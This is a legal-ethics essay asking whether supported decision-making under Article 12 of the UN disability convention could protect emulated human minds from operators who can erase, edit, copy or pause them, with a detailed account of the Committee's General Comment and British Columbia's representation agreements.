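# Supported decision-making as a legal model for emulated persons who depend on their operators

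## Emulated persons, their operators and the question of who decides

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a human mind on a computer. Technicians would scan a person's brain in fine detail and run a software model of it, which should then remember, reason and want things much as the person did. Supported decision-making is an existing legal arrangement, mainly for people with intellectual disabilities, dementia or mental illness. The person keeps the legal power to decide and gets help using it, whereas older law would have given that power to someone else. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, requires states to provide such help.

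An emulated person is a human mind that runs as software built from a detailed brain scan. Such a person might think as clearly as any adult and still depend at every moment on the operator, the party that controls the computer, which could be a company, a university or a relative. Disability law has dealt for decades with how depending on others affects a person's right to decide. It is unclear whether its answer applies to emulated persons. Nobody appears to have published an application of Article 12 to them, so anyone who draws the comparison has to argue for it, and it may fail in places.

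### Scan, model, run

Anders Sandberg, an early writer on the ethics of brain emulation, gave the standard description of it in 2014, and the philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski starts from that description in *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022). One scans a brain, builds a software model faithful to its physiology, and runs it on suitable hardware, so that the software has essentially the same internal causal structure as the brain.

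Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, explain what each step of emulation would require. Researchers first record the living brain's activity, because a wiring diagram does not show how the neurons behave. The scan destroys the brain. After death, technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices often just tens of nanometres thick and image each slice under an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Researchers then turn this map into equations for how each neuron fires and how each connection strengthens or weakens with use, and tune the values until the model reproduces the recordings. To run properly, the model also needs a simulated or robotic body that feeds it sights and sounds and carries out its movements. With these methods, the original person dies before the emulated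 person starts running, so the emulated person has no original body to return to and no second self outside the machine who could complain.

An emulation in this sense is more than a good imitation. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model that has learned from someone's diary. It can reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation reproduces the processes that led to the diary, so it would find the memory or report that it has none.

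No one has come close to emulating a human brain. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to the synapse is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at 0.00007 per cent of the whole, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Complete maps exist for a few small animals, but a map is not enough to emulate a brain. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the doctoral student Davy Deng points out that scientists have long had the full wiring of a one-millimetre worm and still cannot emulate its brain activity. The foundation Carboncopies recounts that in March 2026 the head of the start-up Eon Systems appeared to confirm that his company had uploaded a fruit fly. Neuroscientists objected, according to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, that Eon had joined existing models of the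 fly's brain and body and that the result seemed to lack a spinal cord. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes an AI model of the human brain that researchers will train on scans of roughly 100 people, so it will not emulate any particular person. The Allen Institute, a research nonprofit, reported in May 2026 that scientists expect fly and zebrafish emulations in three to eight years and a human one probably in a few decades.

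What follows assumes that the technology one day works and that an emulated person is a full person with the reasoning of an ordinary adult. Eric Mandelbaum, whose objections Chomanski summarises, argues that consciousness may depend on what neurons are made of, in which case software that copies only their organisation might feel nothing. If so, the legal question disappears. Wang (2026) doubts that anyone could survive the process, since a conscious upload's experience would belong to "it" and no longer to "me". The legal question remains if only Wang is right, because a new person with a dead man's memories needs legal status as much as the dead man would have.

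### What the operator can do

Chomanski quotes Sandberg's observation that anyone with access to the system could erase or change the software and data that make up an emulated person, including their mental states. The person's survival depends on hardware they may not control, and someone could copy them illicitly without detection. Chomanski also cites a 2015 paper by Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza that compares the manager of a simulated world to a god. The manager might adjust a mind's psychological parameters directly, send disasters, or undo the past by returning to an earlier save point. Because an emulated person depends on hardware, whoever runs the program can also pause it.

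The right-hand column below is an inference from how software works.

| Power | What the operator does | What the emulated person would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Erase | Deletes the data and software that make up the person | Nothing |
| Edit | Changes memories, moods, traits or beliefs directly | Perhaps nothing, if the edit also removes its own traces |
| Copy | Duplicates the person, and may run the duplicate elsewhere | Nothing; the duplicate may take itself for the original |
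| Pause | Stops the program and restarts it later, or never | A jump in the date, if the operator lets the true date through |
| Control the surroundings | Settles what the person sees, hears and can reach | Whatever the operator chooses to show |

Much of the law that protects adults depends on a complaint. Someone finds money missing, or wakes up with a bruise, and goes to the police or a lawyer. An emulated person who has been harmed may have nothing to report, and the harm could come from anybody with access, whether the operator, a dishonest employee or an intruder.

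### Degrees of vulnerability

How bad is this, compared with the ways in which everybody depends on other people? Vrousalis (2013), in *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination*, offers a way to be exact about it. He separates absolute vulnerability, such as that of villagers who live beside a volcano, from relational vulnerability, which one cannot describe without mentioning somebody's power. His example is a deep pit with people stuck in it and mudslides coming down. Give a man higher up a rope that would easily get the others out, and their danger now turns on whether he throws it. B is relationally vulnerable to A, on this account, if three things hold:

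1. B lacks something that B needs in order to flourish, or that is part of flourishing.
2. B can get it only from A.
3. A is free to withhold it.

An emulated person meets all three conditions if they need processor time, can get it from only one company, and have a contract that lets the company stop supplying it at will.

Vrousalis presents the conditions as sufficient, so there may be other ways of being vulnerable. Chomanski restates them as an "if and only if", which fits some of the operator's powers awkwardly. An operator who edits a person is doing something to her, and to call this withholding, we would have to count being left alone as a good that only the operator can supply. That is a tolerable stretch, since a hostage depends on the captor for the same good, but Vrousalis's looser wording avoids it.

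Chomanski adds a scale of vulnerability. He calls meeting the full definition "extreme vulnerability" and then relaxes each condition in turn. An emulated translator who earns her own living, for example, would fall short of the extreme case.

The first thing to vary is the number of providers. A threat from one company means much less to the translator if twenty companies can run her than if only that one can. Chomanski requires the providers to be independent of each other, so twenty brands that rent space in the same data centre would count as one. Unlike a tenant changing landlords, the translator cannot move out by herself. Her old operator has to hand over her data and then delete what it still holds, and she has to take its word that it did.

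She is also less vulnerable when the thing she needs is less important. Everything else in her life depends on her running at all, whereas running at half speed would only lose her some clients. An operator who controls only the view from her simulated window has little hold over her, because a dull view would merely annoy her.

The operator's power over an emulated person also depends on how much discretion it has. A company has more power over her if it may switch her off whenever it likes than if it must give sixty days' notice and a reason, and it has less still if it needs a court order. Such limits help only if someone can find out when the company breaks them. Copying her might go unnoticed, whereas her clients will wonder where she is if the company switches her off.

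Chomanski thinks the nearest human comparison is a very small child, except that the emulated person has an adult's mind throughout and the condition may last her whole existence. Friends and airline passengers also make themselves dependent on other people, but they do so by choice, and mostly to a lesser degree or for a few hours. The translator did not choose, unless one holds that she is the same person as the woman whose brain was scanned and that this woman agreed beforehand.

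An entry on vulnerability from NYU Press objects to classing disabled people as "vulnerable populations", since all living beings are vulnerable and differ only in how acutely. Vrousalis notes in a footnote that a walking disability is no handicap where buildings have ramps and lifts, so the vulnerability lies in a relation to other people and what they have built. The comparison between disabled people and emulated persons concerns social and physical arrangements of this kind, and does not suggest that either group has a defect of judgement.

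### Owning a house and being able to sell it

Suppose a retired bus driver owns a house. After a stroke he loses track of figures and speaks with difficulty, and a court appoints his sister as his guardian, with power over his property. He still owns the house, owes the property tax, and is owed damages if a builder wrecks the roof. Lawyers call this legal standing, the ability to hold rights and duties. But if he signs a contract to sell the house, his signature has no effect, because only his sister's now counts. He has lost legal agency, the ability to exercise his rights in a way that the law recognises. Legal capacity covers both standing and agency.

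Mental capacity, by contrast, is his actual skill at making decisions, which varies with the subject, the time of day and how people present the choice. He may be very bad at comparing two mortgage offers but clear that he wants to stay on the street where he has lived for forty years. Guardianship, the most common form of substitute decision-making, uses a finding about his mental capacity to justify removing his legal agency, sometimes over every part of his life at once. Under supported decision-making, he would keep the power to sell. A supporter he trusts would read the papers aloud, go through the figures with him and help the buyer's lawyer understand his speech, but he could still make a bad sale.

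The translator's case is different. Her mental capacity is assumed to be fine, but her legal capacity is undetermined, since no court has yet had an emulated person before it. A legislature could settle the matter with one statute that gave her full standing and agency, and her operator would still hold every power in the table. Unlike the bus driver's troubles, which begin with his skills, hers begin with someone else's access to a machine, and this is the most serious reason to doubt that a model designed to help people understand and communicate has much to offer her. However, an edit could affect her skills as well. It could leave her as confused about figures as the bus driver, or leave her reasoning intact and make her happy to sign whatever the operator puts in front of her.

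### A guardian, or no protection

One answer is to let someone else decide for her own good. The operator might act as her guardian, since it understands the system, or a public body might. A thought experiment of Chomanski's shows the appeal. A genie offers to bring a frozen embryo to life if the child carries an implant that lets one man, Balthasar, change its personality, intelligence and moods, or kill it. Chomanski judges that Balthasar may accept in a world where everyone can be trusted to do what justice requires. But the case is about whether anyone may create such a dependent being, and it settles less about who should decide for it later. A perfectly just Balthasar would presumably let the child make its own decisions once it had grown up. Real operators have costs to recover and, as Chomanski says of real people in general, they may be too ignorant to help even when they mean to.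 Guardianship also normally requires a finding that the person cannot decide, and nobody could honestly make that finding about the translator.

The opposite answer is to treat the translator like any other adult. She may own property, sign contracts and sue without meeting any further legal requirement, so she formally has everything that the bus driver lost. But if she renegotiated the contract for her own hosting, the company could pause her halfway through the talks, or copy her and try out its offers on the copy first. It may not need to do either. Vrousalis notes that a playground bully takes advantage of his power to hit even when he hits nobody, because the other children do as he wants anyway. The translator's signature would be valid, but it would give a court very little evidence of what she wanted.

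Supported decision-making would fall between the two. The translator would keep the power to decide, and the law would provide people and safeguards to ensure that the decision stays hers. The bus driver's supporter can be a friend or neighbour, who has no direct access to his brain. The translator's operator is best placed to explain what a proposed edit would do, but is also the party she most needs protection from.

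## Article 12 and the Committee's reading of it

Anyone who helps with a decision may stand to gain from it, including the bus driver's friend and the translator's operator. The governments that wrote Article 12 asked for safeguards against this, but they could not agree on whether a state may ever let one adult decide for another, and they left the question open. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors how states carry out the convention, answered in *General comment No. 1 (2014)* that a state may never do so. A general comment is the Committee's published interpretation of an article, and many governments reject this interpretation.

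### The five paragraphs

In paragraph 1, states reaffirm that disabled people have a right to recognition everywhere as persons before the law. *Article 12 CRPD* (2018), a chapter in the Oxford commentary on the convention, traces the wording to older human rights documents, whose drafters were thinking of colonised peoples who lacked legal personality. A state would breach paragraph 1 by refusing to register a disabled child's birth or by barring disabled people from inheriting.

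Paragraph 2 gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others, in every area of life. Only one earlier UN human rights treaty, the convention on discrimination against women, had used the term. Many women at the time could not own property, borrow money or sign contracts without the consent of a husband or male relative.

Paragraph 3 obliges states to give people access to the support they may need in using their legal capacity. It does not mention supported decision-making, which is only one kind of support. Other kinds that would help the bus driver include a bank loan agreement rewritten in plain language and a law that lets him write down his wishes before a second stroke.

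Most of the argument is about paragraph 4, which requires safeguards against abuse for every measure that relates to the exercise of legal capacity. These measures must respect the person's rights, will and preferences, be free of conflict of interest and undue influence, suit the person's circumstances and end as soon as possible. An independent and impartial authority or court must review them regularly. On a plain reading, the translator's operator could not be her supporter when she negotiates over hosting, because the operator is the other party to the contract.

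Paragraph 5 applies these principles to property and money. States must ensure that disabled people can own and inherit property, control their own finances, and get loans and mortgages as other people can. States must also ensure that nobody takes disabled people's property arbitrarily.

### Holding rights and using them

Governments and disability organisations negotiated the convention from 2002 to 2006. Some delegations thought that laws could limit legal agency, the capacity to act, but not legal standing, the capacity to hold rights. The International Disability Caucus, a coalition of disabled people's organisations and their allies, rejected this view because a person who cannot act in law cannot run their own life.

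Canada proposed a text that would have let an independent authority find someone unable to exercise legal capacity even with support, and appoint a representative to exercise it for them. Many states liked the proposal, but many of the non-governmental organisations adamantly opposed it. *Article 12 CRPD* recounts how the chairman later asked the Caucus whether there were no extreme cases that called for a guardian. Its representative replied that support ranges from zero to 100 per cent. The chairman asked whether 100 per cent support was not simply substitute decision-making. The representative answered that the Caucus did not want to legitimise guardianship, and that a need for 100 per cent support would fall to 99 per cent, then 98. This answer suits the bus driver, who may recover some of his speech, much better than someone who will never wake up.

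Canada then suggested that the convention not mention substitute decision-making, and the Caucus and many states agreed. Others still wanted guardianship in the text. A group of states wrote a new version that mixed safeguards for guardianship with safeguards for support, and most of it became paragraph 4. Dhanda, an advocate of universal legal capacity who took part in the talks, compared it to a periscope through which each side could see what it wanted.

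At the last session, in 2006, a footnote that nobody had debated appeared in the draft. It defined "legal capacity" in Arabic, Chinese and Russian as the capacity for rights and not the capacity to act. This alarmed the disability organisations, which had fought for the capacity to act. Diplomats had never seen a footnote in an agreement of this kind. The negotiators removed the footnote after heated talks.

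The deletion is good evidence that "legal capacity" in Article 12 includes the power to act. So is paragraph 5, because nobody can control their own financial affairs without acting. But the history does not show that states agreed to end guardianship. Dhanda concedes that the text does not prohibit substitute decision-making, though she thinks it must be read in light of the campaign that produced it. Martin and colleagues went through the records and found no state representative who said outright that substitute decision-making should end. Schulze, who has also written on the negotiations, believes they still achieved the shift to supported decision-making.

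### States that kept guardianship

A state ratifying a treaty may attach a reservation, which excludes or changes an obligation, or an interpretive declaration, which sets out how the state understands one. Loper and Petersen (2021), in *Legal Capacity and the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities*, quote several that concern Article 12. Australia declared that the convention allows others to decide on a person's behalf where necessary, as a last resort and with safeguards. Canada reserved the right to use substitute decision-making in appropriate circumstances, also with safeguards. Norway, the Netherlands and Singapore made similar statements. Egypt went much further, declaring that under its law disabled people can acquire rights and responsibilities but lack the capacity to perform, which restores the substance of the footnote deleted from the draft of Article 12.

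Loper and Petersen can accept the Australian and Canadian declarations if those governments apply them in good faith, but they think Egypt's destroys the right altogether. They know of no state that has objected to any of the three. More than 30 legal experts signed an opinion that reservations to Article 12 are invalid, though it did not assess the individual declarations. The Australian Law Reform Commission recommended withdrawing Australia's declaration. The Committee has also asked states to withdraw theirs, with little success. The Irish Times reported in August 2026 that Ireland had told the Committee it would keep substitute decision-making for cases where this was "necessary".

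### General Comment No. 1, step by step

The Committee bases its reading on the distinction between legal capacity and mental capacity. In paragraph 13 of the Comment, it concludes that a lack of decision-making skill, real or supposed, must never justify taking away legal capacity. This is compatible with some people deciding better than others. Even if the bus driver is as bad with figures as the court found, on the Committee's reading he is entitled to help with them, and the court has no ground for appointing his sister.

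Most legal systems do make legal capacity depend on some finding about the mind, and in paragraph 15 the Committee rejects three ways of doing so:

- **Status.** The law looks at a diagnosis. The bus driver has had a stroke, so he may not sell.
- **Outcome.** The law looks at the decision. He has agreed to sell for half the market price, so he may not sell.
- **Functional.** The law looks at how he decides. He cannot follow the contract or weigh the price against the alternatives, so he may not sell.

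The functional approach is the most widely admired, because it deals with one decision at a time and does not penalise people for eccentric choices. England and Wales use a version of it in the Mental Capacity Act 2005. A person fails the test if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain makes him unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. The Committee objects that officials apply such tests to disabled people in a discriminatory way. It also objects that the tests depend on the assumption that an assessor can accurately judge the inner workings of a human mind, and that a person who fails loses a basic right as a result.

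The objection about inner workings applies less clearly to the translator, because her operator can inspect the data that make up her mind, though inspecting the data is far from knowing whether she has understood a contract. A better reason not to make her legal capacity depend on a functional test is that an operator able to edit her could make her fail it and then ask a court to appoint a guardian.

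Under paragraph 21, best interests are no longer an acceptable standard for adults. If supporters still cannot establish what a person wants after significant efforts, they must go by the best interpretation of that person's will and preferences. Suppose the bus driver has a second stroke and cannot communicate. If his sister had to act in his best interests, she might move him to a flat because the stairs are dangerous. Under the best-interpretation standard, she would have to start from his forty years on the street and anything he had said about leaving it.

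Supporters can also pressure people into decisions. Under paragraph 22, undue influence occurs where dealings between supporter and supported person show signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation. Protection against it must still leave people free to take risks and make mistakes. *Article 12 CRPD* identifies a dilemma in helping someone who may not recognise that he is under undue influence. Outsiders who help uninvited act against what he says he wants, but the influence makes what he says unreliable. The translator has a further problem, because the Committee looks for signs in how two people deal with each other, and an operator can edit her without dealing with her at all.

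In paragraph 29 the Committee sets out nine requirements for a system of support:

- (a) Everyone can get support, however much of it they need.
- (b) All support, including the most intensive kind, follows the person's will and preferences and not other people's view of what is best.
- (c) An unusual way of communicating is no obstacle, even if very few people understand it.
- (d) The law recognises supporters whom the person has formally chosen, and the state helps to create support for people who are isolated. A third party, such as a bank, can check who the supporter is, and can challenge a supporter who seems to be acting against the person's wishes.
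- (e) Support costs the person little or nothing.
- (f) Accepting support does not cost the person other rights, such as voting, marrying, having children or consenting to treatment.
- (g) The person may refuse support, and may end or change the relationship with a supporter at any time.
- (h) Safeguards cover every process that concerns legal capacity or support, and their goal is respect for the person's will and preferences.
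- (i) Nobody has to pass or fail a mental capacity assessment to get support. States need new, non-discriminatory ways of finding out who needs it.

The Committee holds that a state does not comply with Article 12 if it sets up supported decision-making but keeps guardianship alongside it. States must replace guardianship entirely, and they must begin as soon as they ratify the Convention, whatever their budget. The Committee applies the same reasoning to forced psychiatric treatment and to institutions whose directors hold the residents' legal capacity.

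### How "and" became "or"

A state that wants to comply has to know what it must abolish. In paragraph 27 the Committee names three features of substitute decision-making:

1. The law removes a person's legal capacity, even if only for a single decision.
2. Someone else can appoint the decision-maker, and can do so against the person's will.
3. The decision-maker goes by the person's supposed objective best interests and not by the person's own will and preferences.

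In 2014 the Committee joined these three criteria with "and", so an arrangement had to meet all of them to count. In January 2018 it published *General comment No. 1 (2014) Corrigendum* (2018), a one-paragraph correction that replaced "and" with "or", so meeting any one of them is now enough.

Suppose a legislature reforms the bus driver's guardianship. A court still removes his power to sell the house and appoints his sister whether or not he agrees, but a new statute requires her to do what he would want and disregard his best interests. This arrangement has features 1 and 2 but not feature 3. It was not substitute decision-making under the 2014 wording, so the state could have kept it, but it is under the 2018 wording, so the state must abolish it.

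The correction closed an obvious loophole for governments that would change only the guardian's instructions. It also widened the definition considerably. If the bus driver had chosen his sister himself and kept all his own powers, a statute requiring her to decide in his best interests would now be enough for the arrangement to meet the definition. The Committee left the introduction to the list unchanged, so it still describes the three features as "common characteristics" of such regimes, which is odd if a regime can have just one of them.

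### Critics and defenders

General comments do not bind states. When the Committee circulated its draft in 2013, many governments objected, and Germany wrote that not even a substantial minority of states shared the interpretation. The Committee kept its position. Loper and Petersen think it misread the text. Paragraph 4 of Article 12 requires respect for a person's will and preferences, and they take this to mean that the state must give both due regard, which is more than taking them into account but less than always complying with them. Martin and colleagues argue that the call for regular review by a court or similar body also seems to imply that some measures will restrict people. In support of the Committee's reading, the convention's first general principle includes the freedom to make one's own choices, and protection is not among the general principles.

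Critics and defenders also disagree about whether a functional test discriminates. Loper and Petersen compare it to a driving test. People with intellectual disabilities may fail a driving test more often than others, but lawyers would normally then ask whether the test serves a legitimate aim, such as road safety, by proportionate means. Loper and Petersen would therefore allow a test of decision-making that applied to anyone whose ability was in doubt, regardless of diagnosis. Other critics mention people without disabilities who would fail, such as a heart patient made delirious by medication or a man who is drunk.

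Flynn and Arstein-Kerslake, who defended universal legal capacity in a 2014 article, hold that even a neutrally worded capacity test would violate Article 12. The comparison with a drunk man is weak because he will regain his power to decide by morning, whereas the campaign for Article 12 was about people who lose theirs for years, and with it perhaps their home or the chance to have children. *Article 12 CRPD* points out that designers built these tests to detect kinds of thinking that are more common in some clinical groups, so even a perfectly even-handed test would pick out mainly disabled people. Critics of universal legal capacity then have to justify the test by what guardianship does for those who fail it, and the evidence on that is as thin as the evidence on whether support works.

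Dawson disputes the Committee's claim that nobody can judge the inner workings of another person's mind. Criminal courts have to decide what defendants intended and believed, so if the Committee is right, convictions are as hard to justify as guardianship orders. Minkowitz, who represented the World Network of Users and Survivors of Psychiatry in the drafting of the Convention, accepts that people with legal capacity are responsible for what they do. She supports replacing the insanity defence with defences open to everyone, and wants courts to treat unusual beliefs like any others. Her position is consistent, but it does not answer Dawson, because a court would still have to find out what the defendant believed.

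Doctors have been particularly hostile to the Comment. Freeman and colleagues criticised it in *Reversing Hard Won Victories in the Name of Human Rights*, published in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2015, and in 2018 Scholten and Gather wrote about adverse consequences for people with mental disabilities. Loper and Petersen cite both papers on the harm that full compliance might do. Their own example is jury service, from which the Committee would not let a state exclude anyone because of their decision-making ability. A juror with dementia might forget the evidence before the jury retires, which could violate the defendant's right to a fair trial. Minkowitz weighs the harms differently, and has stated that she would rather die than go through another round of forced psychiatry. Not all survivors of psychiatric treatment agree with her. Plumb objects less to intervention itself than to the kind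 of intervention people get and what it does to them.

Loper and Petersen also suspect that the Comment has backfired. The Committee criticises every reform that stops short of abolition, and has criticised even Canada and Australia, which are leaders in supported decision-making, so a cautious government may prefer to keep its old law. Their main example is Hong Kong, which largely ignored the subject in its 2018 report to the Committee, but one jurisdiction is limited evidence. In August 2026 the UN's deputy human rights chief, Awa Dabo, named Peru, Colombia, Costa Rica and Spain as countries where the first steps of reform were visible (UN Geneva, 2026).

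### Coma, crisis and danger

Freeman and colleagues argue that the Committee must allow exceptions for cases such as coma. An unconscious man cannot choose a supporter or tell one anything, and somebody has to decide about his treatment. Defenders of the Committee's reading reply that the best-interpretation standard already covers him. They call a decision made this way a facilitated decision. *Article 12 CRPD* explains that it can fall outside the Committee's definition of substitute decision-making because nobody appoints the proxy against the man's will and the proxy follows the best interpretation of what he would want. Since 2018, the proxy has had to avoid all three features of that definition, listed in paragraph 27, so defenders must also maintain that the man keeps his full legal capacity while someone else exercises it.

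Francis and Silvers try to make sense of this by treating the proxy as a kind of prosthesis through which the unconscious man decides. Arstein-Kerslake, though she defends the Committee's approach, notes that a supporter is not mechanical and will influence the decision. If the man woke up and disliked what had happened, he would hardly think he had decided it. Many writers prefer to say openly that the supporter decides, because the supporter then owes the man legal duties. The reply gives hospitals a usable rule, but it keeps the ban on deciding for others partly by redefining it.

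A paused emulated person is in a similar position, but she could plan for it precisely. The Committee wants people to be able to write advance directives that state when they take effect, without this depending on an assessment of mental capacity. The translator's directive could take effect once she had been paused for 24 hours.

A person in crisis may be able to say what he wants, but what he says can conflict with other things he wants. Loper and Petersen imagine someone on a hallucinogenic drug who wants to hurt himself now but has always wanted to live. Richardson describes a person with severe anorexia who does not want to eat but does not want to die. The Committee insists on respect for people's decisions at all times, including in crises. Szmukler, a psychiatrist, replies that one may sometimes act against what a person is saying. He distinguishes the will, meaning deeply held and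 reasonably stable values, from a passing preference, however strongly expressed. On his view, helping the will prevail does not replace the person's decision with one's own. Germany's Constitutional Court has reasoned similarly.

Many defenders of the Committee distrust this, because a doctor looking for a patient's authentic will may find whatever suits the doctor. Flynn and Arstein-Kerslake advise assuming, when in doubt, that people intend what they do. But they accept that a single refusal of help from someone who is harming herself may not represent what she truly wants.

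If an edit has made the translator happy to sign a bad contract with her operator, a rule that follows only her present wishes would let her sign it. Szmukler's rule would let a court compare those wishes with the values she held before the edit. But it would also let a court overrule her if she had simply changed her mind, unless someone could prove whether an edit had taken place.

Flynn and Arstein-Kerslake would let the state intervene where there is a risk of imminent and serious harm to someone's life, health or safety, on the same terms for everybody, disabled or not. Intervention would have to be proportionate, so a police officer could pull back a person about to jump from a high building, but a hospital could not force food or medication on them. Minkowitz sees no principled line between the parts of bodily autonomy this protects and those it gives up, and Dhanda asks how it differs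 from the old laws. One difference is that the rule would apply to everyone, which may make legislators think harder about how far it should go.

Danger to other people is an even harder problem. If a court acquits someone who attacked a neighbour during a delusion and might attack again, Slobogin would allow psychiatric detention for as long as the person is dangerous. Minkowitz rejects such detention. Under her proposals, a jury that expects another attack would have to either convict someone who barely understood what he was doing or send him home.

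### Findings from 2025 and 2026

The Committee has maintained its view in its reviews of individual states. *IDA's Compilation of CRPD Committee's Concluding Observations* (2025), from the International Disability Alliance, records that in 2025 the Committee urged Canada to eliminate substitute decision-making. It also found that British Columbia's Mental Health Act, which deems patients to have consented, goes beyond even what Canada's declaration allows. In Finland, the Committee found many people still under guardianship despite reforms. It asked the European Union to stop helping member states join the Hague Convention of 2000 on the protection of adults, through which countries recognise each other's guardianship orders.

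Some of the 2025 findings concern people whose reasoning nobody questions. North Korea's civil law requires people with disabilities "in physical function" to act through parents or guardians. Banks in the Dominican Republic class blind customers as illiterate and make them bring witnesses. These cases resemble the translator's more than the bus driver's does, because people lost some of their legal agency over a bodily difference or the need to have a page read aloud.

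UN Geneva (2026) reported that in March 2026 the Committee again called on the Council of Europe to withdraw a draft protocol that would permit forced treatment and institutionalisation, and that the Council's own parliamentary assembly had unanimously rejected the draft. Disability Insider's *UN disability rights committee publishes findings on 5 nations* reports that at its next session, in August, the Committee told Chile, Lithuania and Slovakia to end substitute decision-making and provide support. Chile still lets courts declare people legally incapable and regards this as protection. Lithuania restricts the legal capacity of thousands of people and offers supported decision-making only as a pilot in a few regions. Slovakia is drafting a new civil code that keeps both restrictions on legal capacity and the "best interest" principle.

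### Human beings and other persons

In the Comment, the Committee attributes legal standing and legal agency to all people "simply by virtue of being human". An emulated person may not be human in that sense. The translator remembers a human childhood but has no human body, and nothing in the drafting history suggests that the negotiators had anyone like her in mind, so the treaty may create no obligations toward her. A legislature could still borrow the design by giving her legal capacity that no test can remove, supporters whom she chooses and may dismiss, and a court that checks for conflicts of interest. Legal personality need not be limited to human beings, since Bolivia has granted it to Mother Earth, but a statute that granted the translator only personality would leave open what rights she had and who could exercise them.

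## British Columbia and Sweden: supporters chosen by the person

British Columbia and Sweden already let people choose their own supporters before the UN convention existed. In British Columbia, an adult signs an agreement that names a representative. In Sweden, a person with serious mental illness can get help from a paid professional, called a personal ombud, who acts only on that person's instructions. Neither arrangement requires a court to find first that the person cannot make decisions.

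### Making a representation agreement

Many of the people who most need a representative would fail an ordinary test of capacity to make a contract. British Columbia's *Representation Agreement Act* (1996), in the version current to December 2025, gets round this with a lower threshold for agreements about everyday matters. The bus driver could make such an agreement even if he were incapable of making a contract, managing his health care or running his routine finances. Anyone judging whether he can make it must consider all relevant factors, and section 8 lists four as examples:

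- He communicates a desire to have a representative make decisions, help with them, or stop making them.
- He shows choices and preferences, and can express approval or disapproval of other people.
- He is aware that the representative may make decisions or choices that affect him.
- He has a relationship of trust with the representative.

The law presumes that he is capable until someone shows otherwise, and nobody may treat his difficulty in speaking as proof that he does not understand. Even if he cannot compare two mortgage offers, he has a good case for naming his sister if he brightens when she arrives, turns away from his nephew, and understands that she will make some choices for him.

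This is a humane test, but a swindler who has spent months being kind to a lonely man will do well on the second and fourth factors, approval and trust. The translator's operator could produce the same approval and trust with a single edit to the translator.

The formalities give some protection. The agreement must be in writing, and the bus driver must sign it in front of two witnesses, or one if the witness is a lawyer or notary. If he physically cannot sign, another adult may do so in his presence and at his direction. His sister and her husband, children and parents cannot be witnesses. A witness must understand the way he communicates or have an interpreter. Nobody may require an agreement as a condition of supplying goods or services, so a nursing home cannot insist on one before it gives him a room.

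### What a representative may do

Under an everyday (section 7) agreement, the sister may help the bus driver decide or may decide on his behalf. She can handle his personal care, most of his health care, and lawsuits other than divorce. She can also pay his bills, collect his pension, buy his food and make investments. The Act's examples of routine finance do not include selling a house, so the agreement may not cover the sale that started his troubles. She cannot refuse treatment that he needs to stay alive, and she cannot have him restrained or moved if he objects.

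Under section 9, an adult can make a broader agreement about personal care and health care, but only if he can understand its nature and consequences. The representative may then decide where the adult lives and whom he sees, and may refuse life-saving treatment for him. The adult can also authorise the representative to consent to treatment that the adult later refuses. A woman who knows that she turns down medication in every crisis, and regrets it afterwards, might want this. The translator could sign a section 9 agreement too, if the law counted her as an adult, because nothing is wrong with her understanding.

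Under either section, a representative cannot make or change a will, or consent to sterilisation for non-therapeutic purposes. An adult also cannot authorise a representative to refuse psychiatric treatment while the adult is detained under the province's Mental Health Act, although many patients would want a representative for this most of all. The Committee criticised that Act's "deemed consent" in 2025.

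When the sister helps or decides, she must follow an order set out in section 16:

1. She consults her brother, as far as is reasonable, to find out what he wants now.
2. She does what he wants if it is reasonable to do so.
3. If she cannot find out, or it would be unreasonable to comply, she follows any instructions or wishes he expressed while he was capable.
4. If she knows of none, she goes by his beliefs and values.
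5. If she does not know those either, she acts in his best interests.

Suppose a man who has had a stroke wants to stay in his house, and his representative thinks the stairs will kill him. She might judge his wish unreasonable, but she would then have to follow what he had said for years before the stroke, that he would never leave the street. She could not go straight to his best interests, as a guardian under the older standard could. A section 9 agreement can instead bind the representative only to what the adult wanted while capable.

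### The case against calling it support

The main criticism of the Act is that a representative may still decide for the adult. Supporters under American support agreements only help, whereas the British Columbian Act lets the agreement authorize a representative to help or to decide. It also keeps best interests as a last resort, a standard the Committee regards as unacceptable for adults. One defence is that a representative should rarely need this last resort, since someone the adult trusts will usually know something of his values. The word "reasonable" is harder to defend, because the representative is the first to judge what is reasonable and may herself find the adult's wishes inconvenient.

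Section 36 has a less obvious weakness. It lets an adult who is capable still do anything he has authorised a representative to do, which protects people who sign an agreement early and want to go on managing their own affairs. It does not help the bus driver if his bank decides that he is incapable. The Act makes it easy for him to choose someone to act for him, but it does not restore his power to sign for himself. Article 12 promises him legal capacity, and on this point the agreement is much closer to a friendly form of guardianship than its reputation suggests. An agreement also does not rule out a guardian, because the provincial Supreme Court keeps its inherent power to protect people who cannot protect themselves.

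British Columbia has no statutory register from which to count how many people use these agreements or how often representatives overrule them. The original *Representation Agreement Act* (1993) had a section protecting registry staff, and the current Act still defines a "registrar", but the legislature repealed the provision that would have established the registry before it came into force. A bank that wants to check who represents someone therefore has to rely on the document it is given.

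### Carers, relatives and monitors

Section 5 bars an adult from choosing a representative who is paid to give him personal care or health care, or who works for a facility where he lives and through which he receives care. The bus driver could not name his home nurse or the cook at his care home. A carer who also represented him could agree on his behalf to more hours of her own services, and he would have nobody else to ask whether he needed them.

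The Act makes an exception for a child, parent or spouse, who may serve even if he or she is also the paid carer or works at the facility. Siblings are not included, so the bus driver could not both pay his sister to look after him and name her as his representative. The exception makes sense for a woman whose daughter gave up a job to care for her, because the daughter may be the only person she trusts. But it also removes the protection in the households where one person is most likely to control everything. Standing to inherit does not by itself create a conflict of interest under the Act either, so the sister may cut her brother's spending on himself while expecting to inherit whatever he saves.

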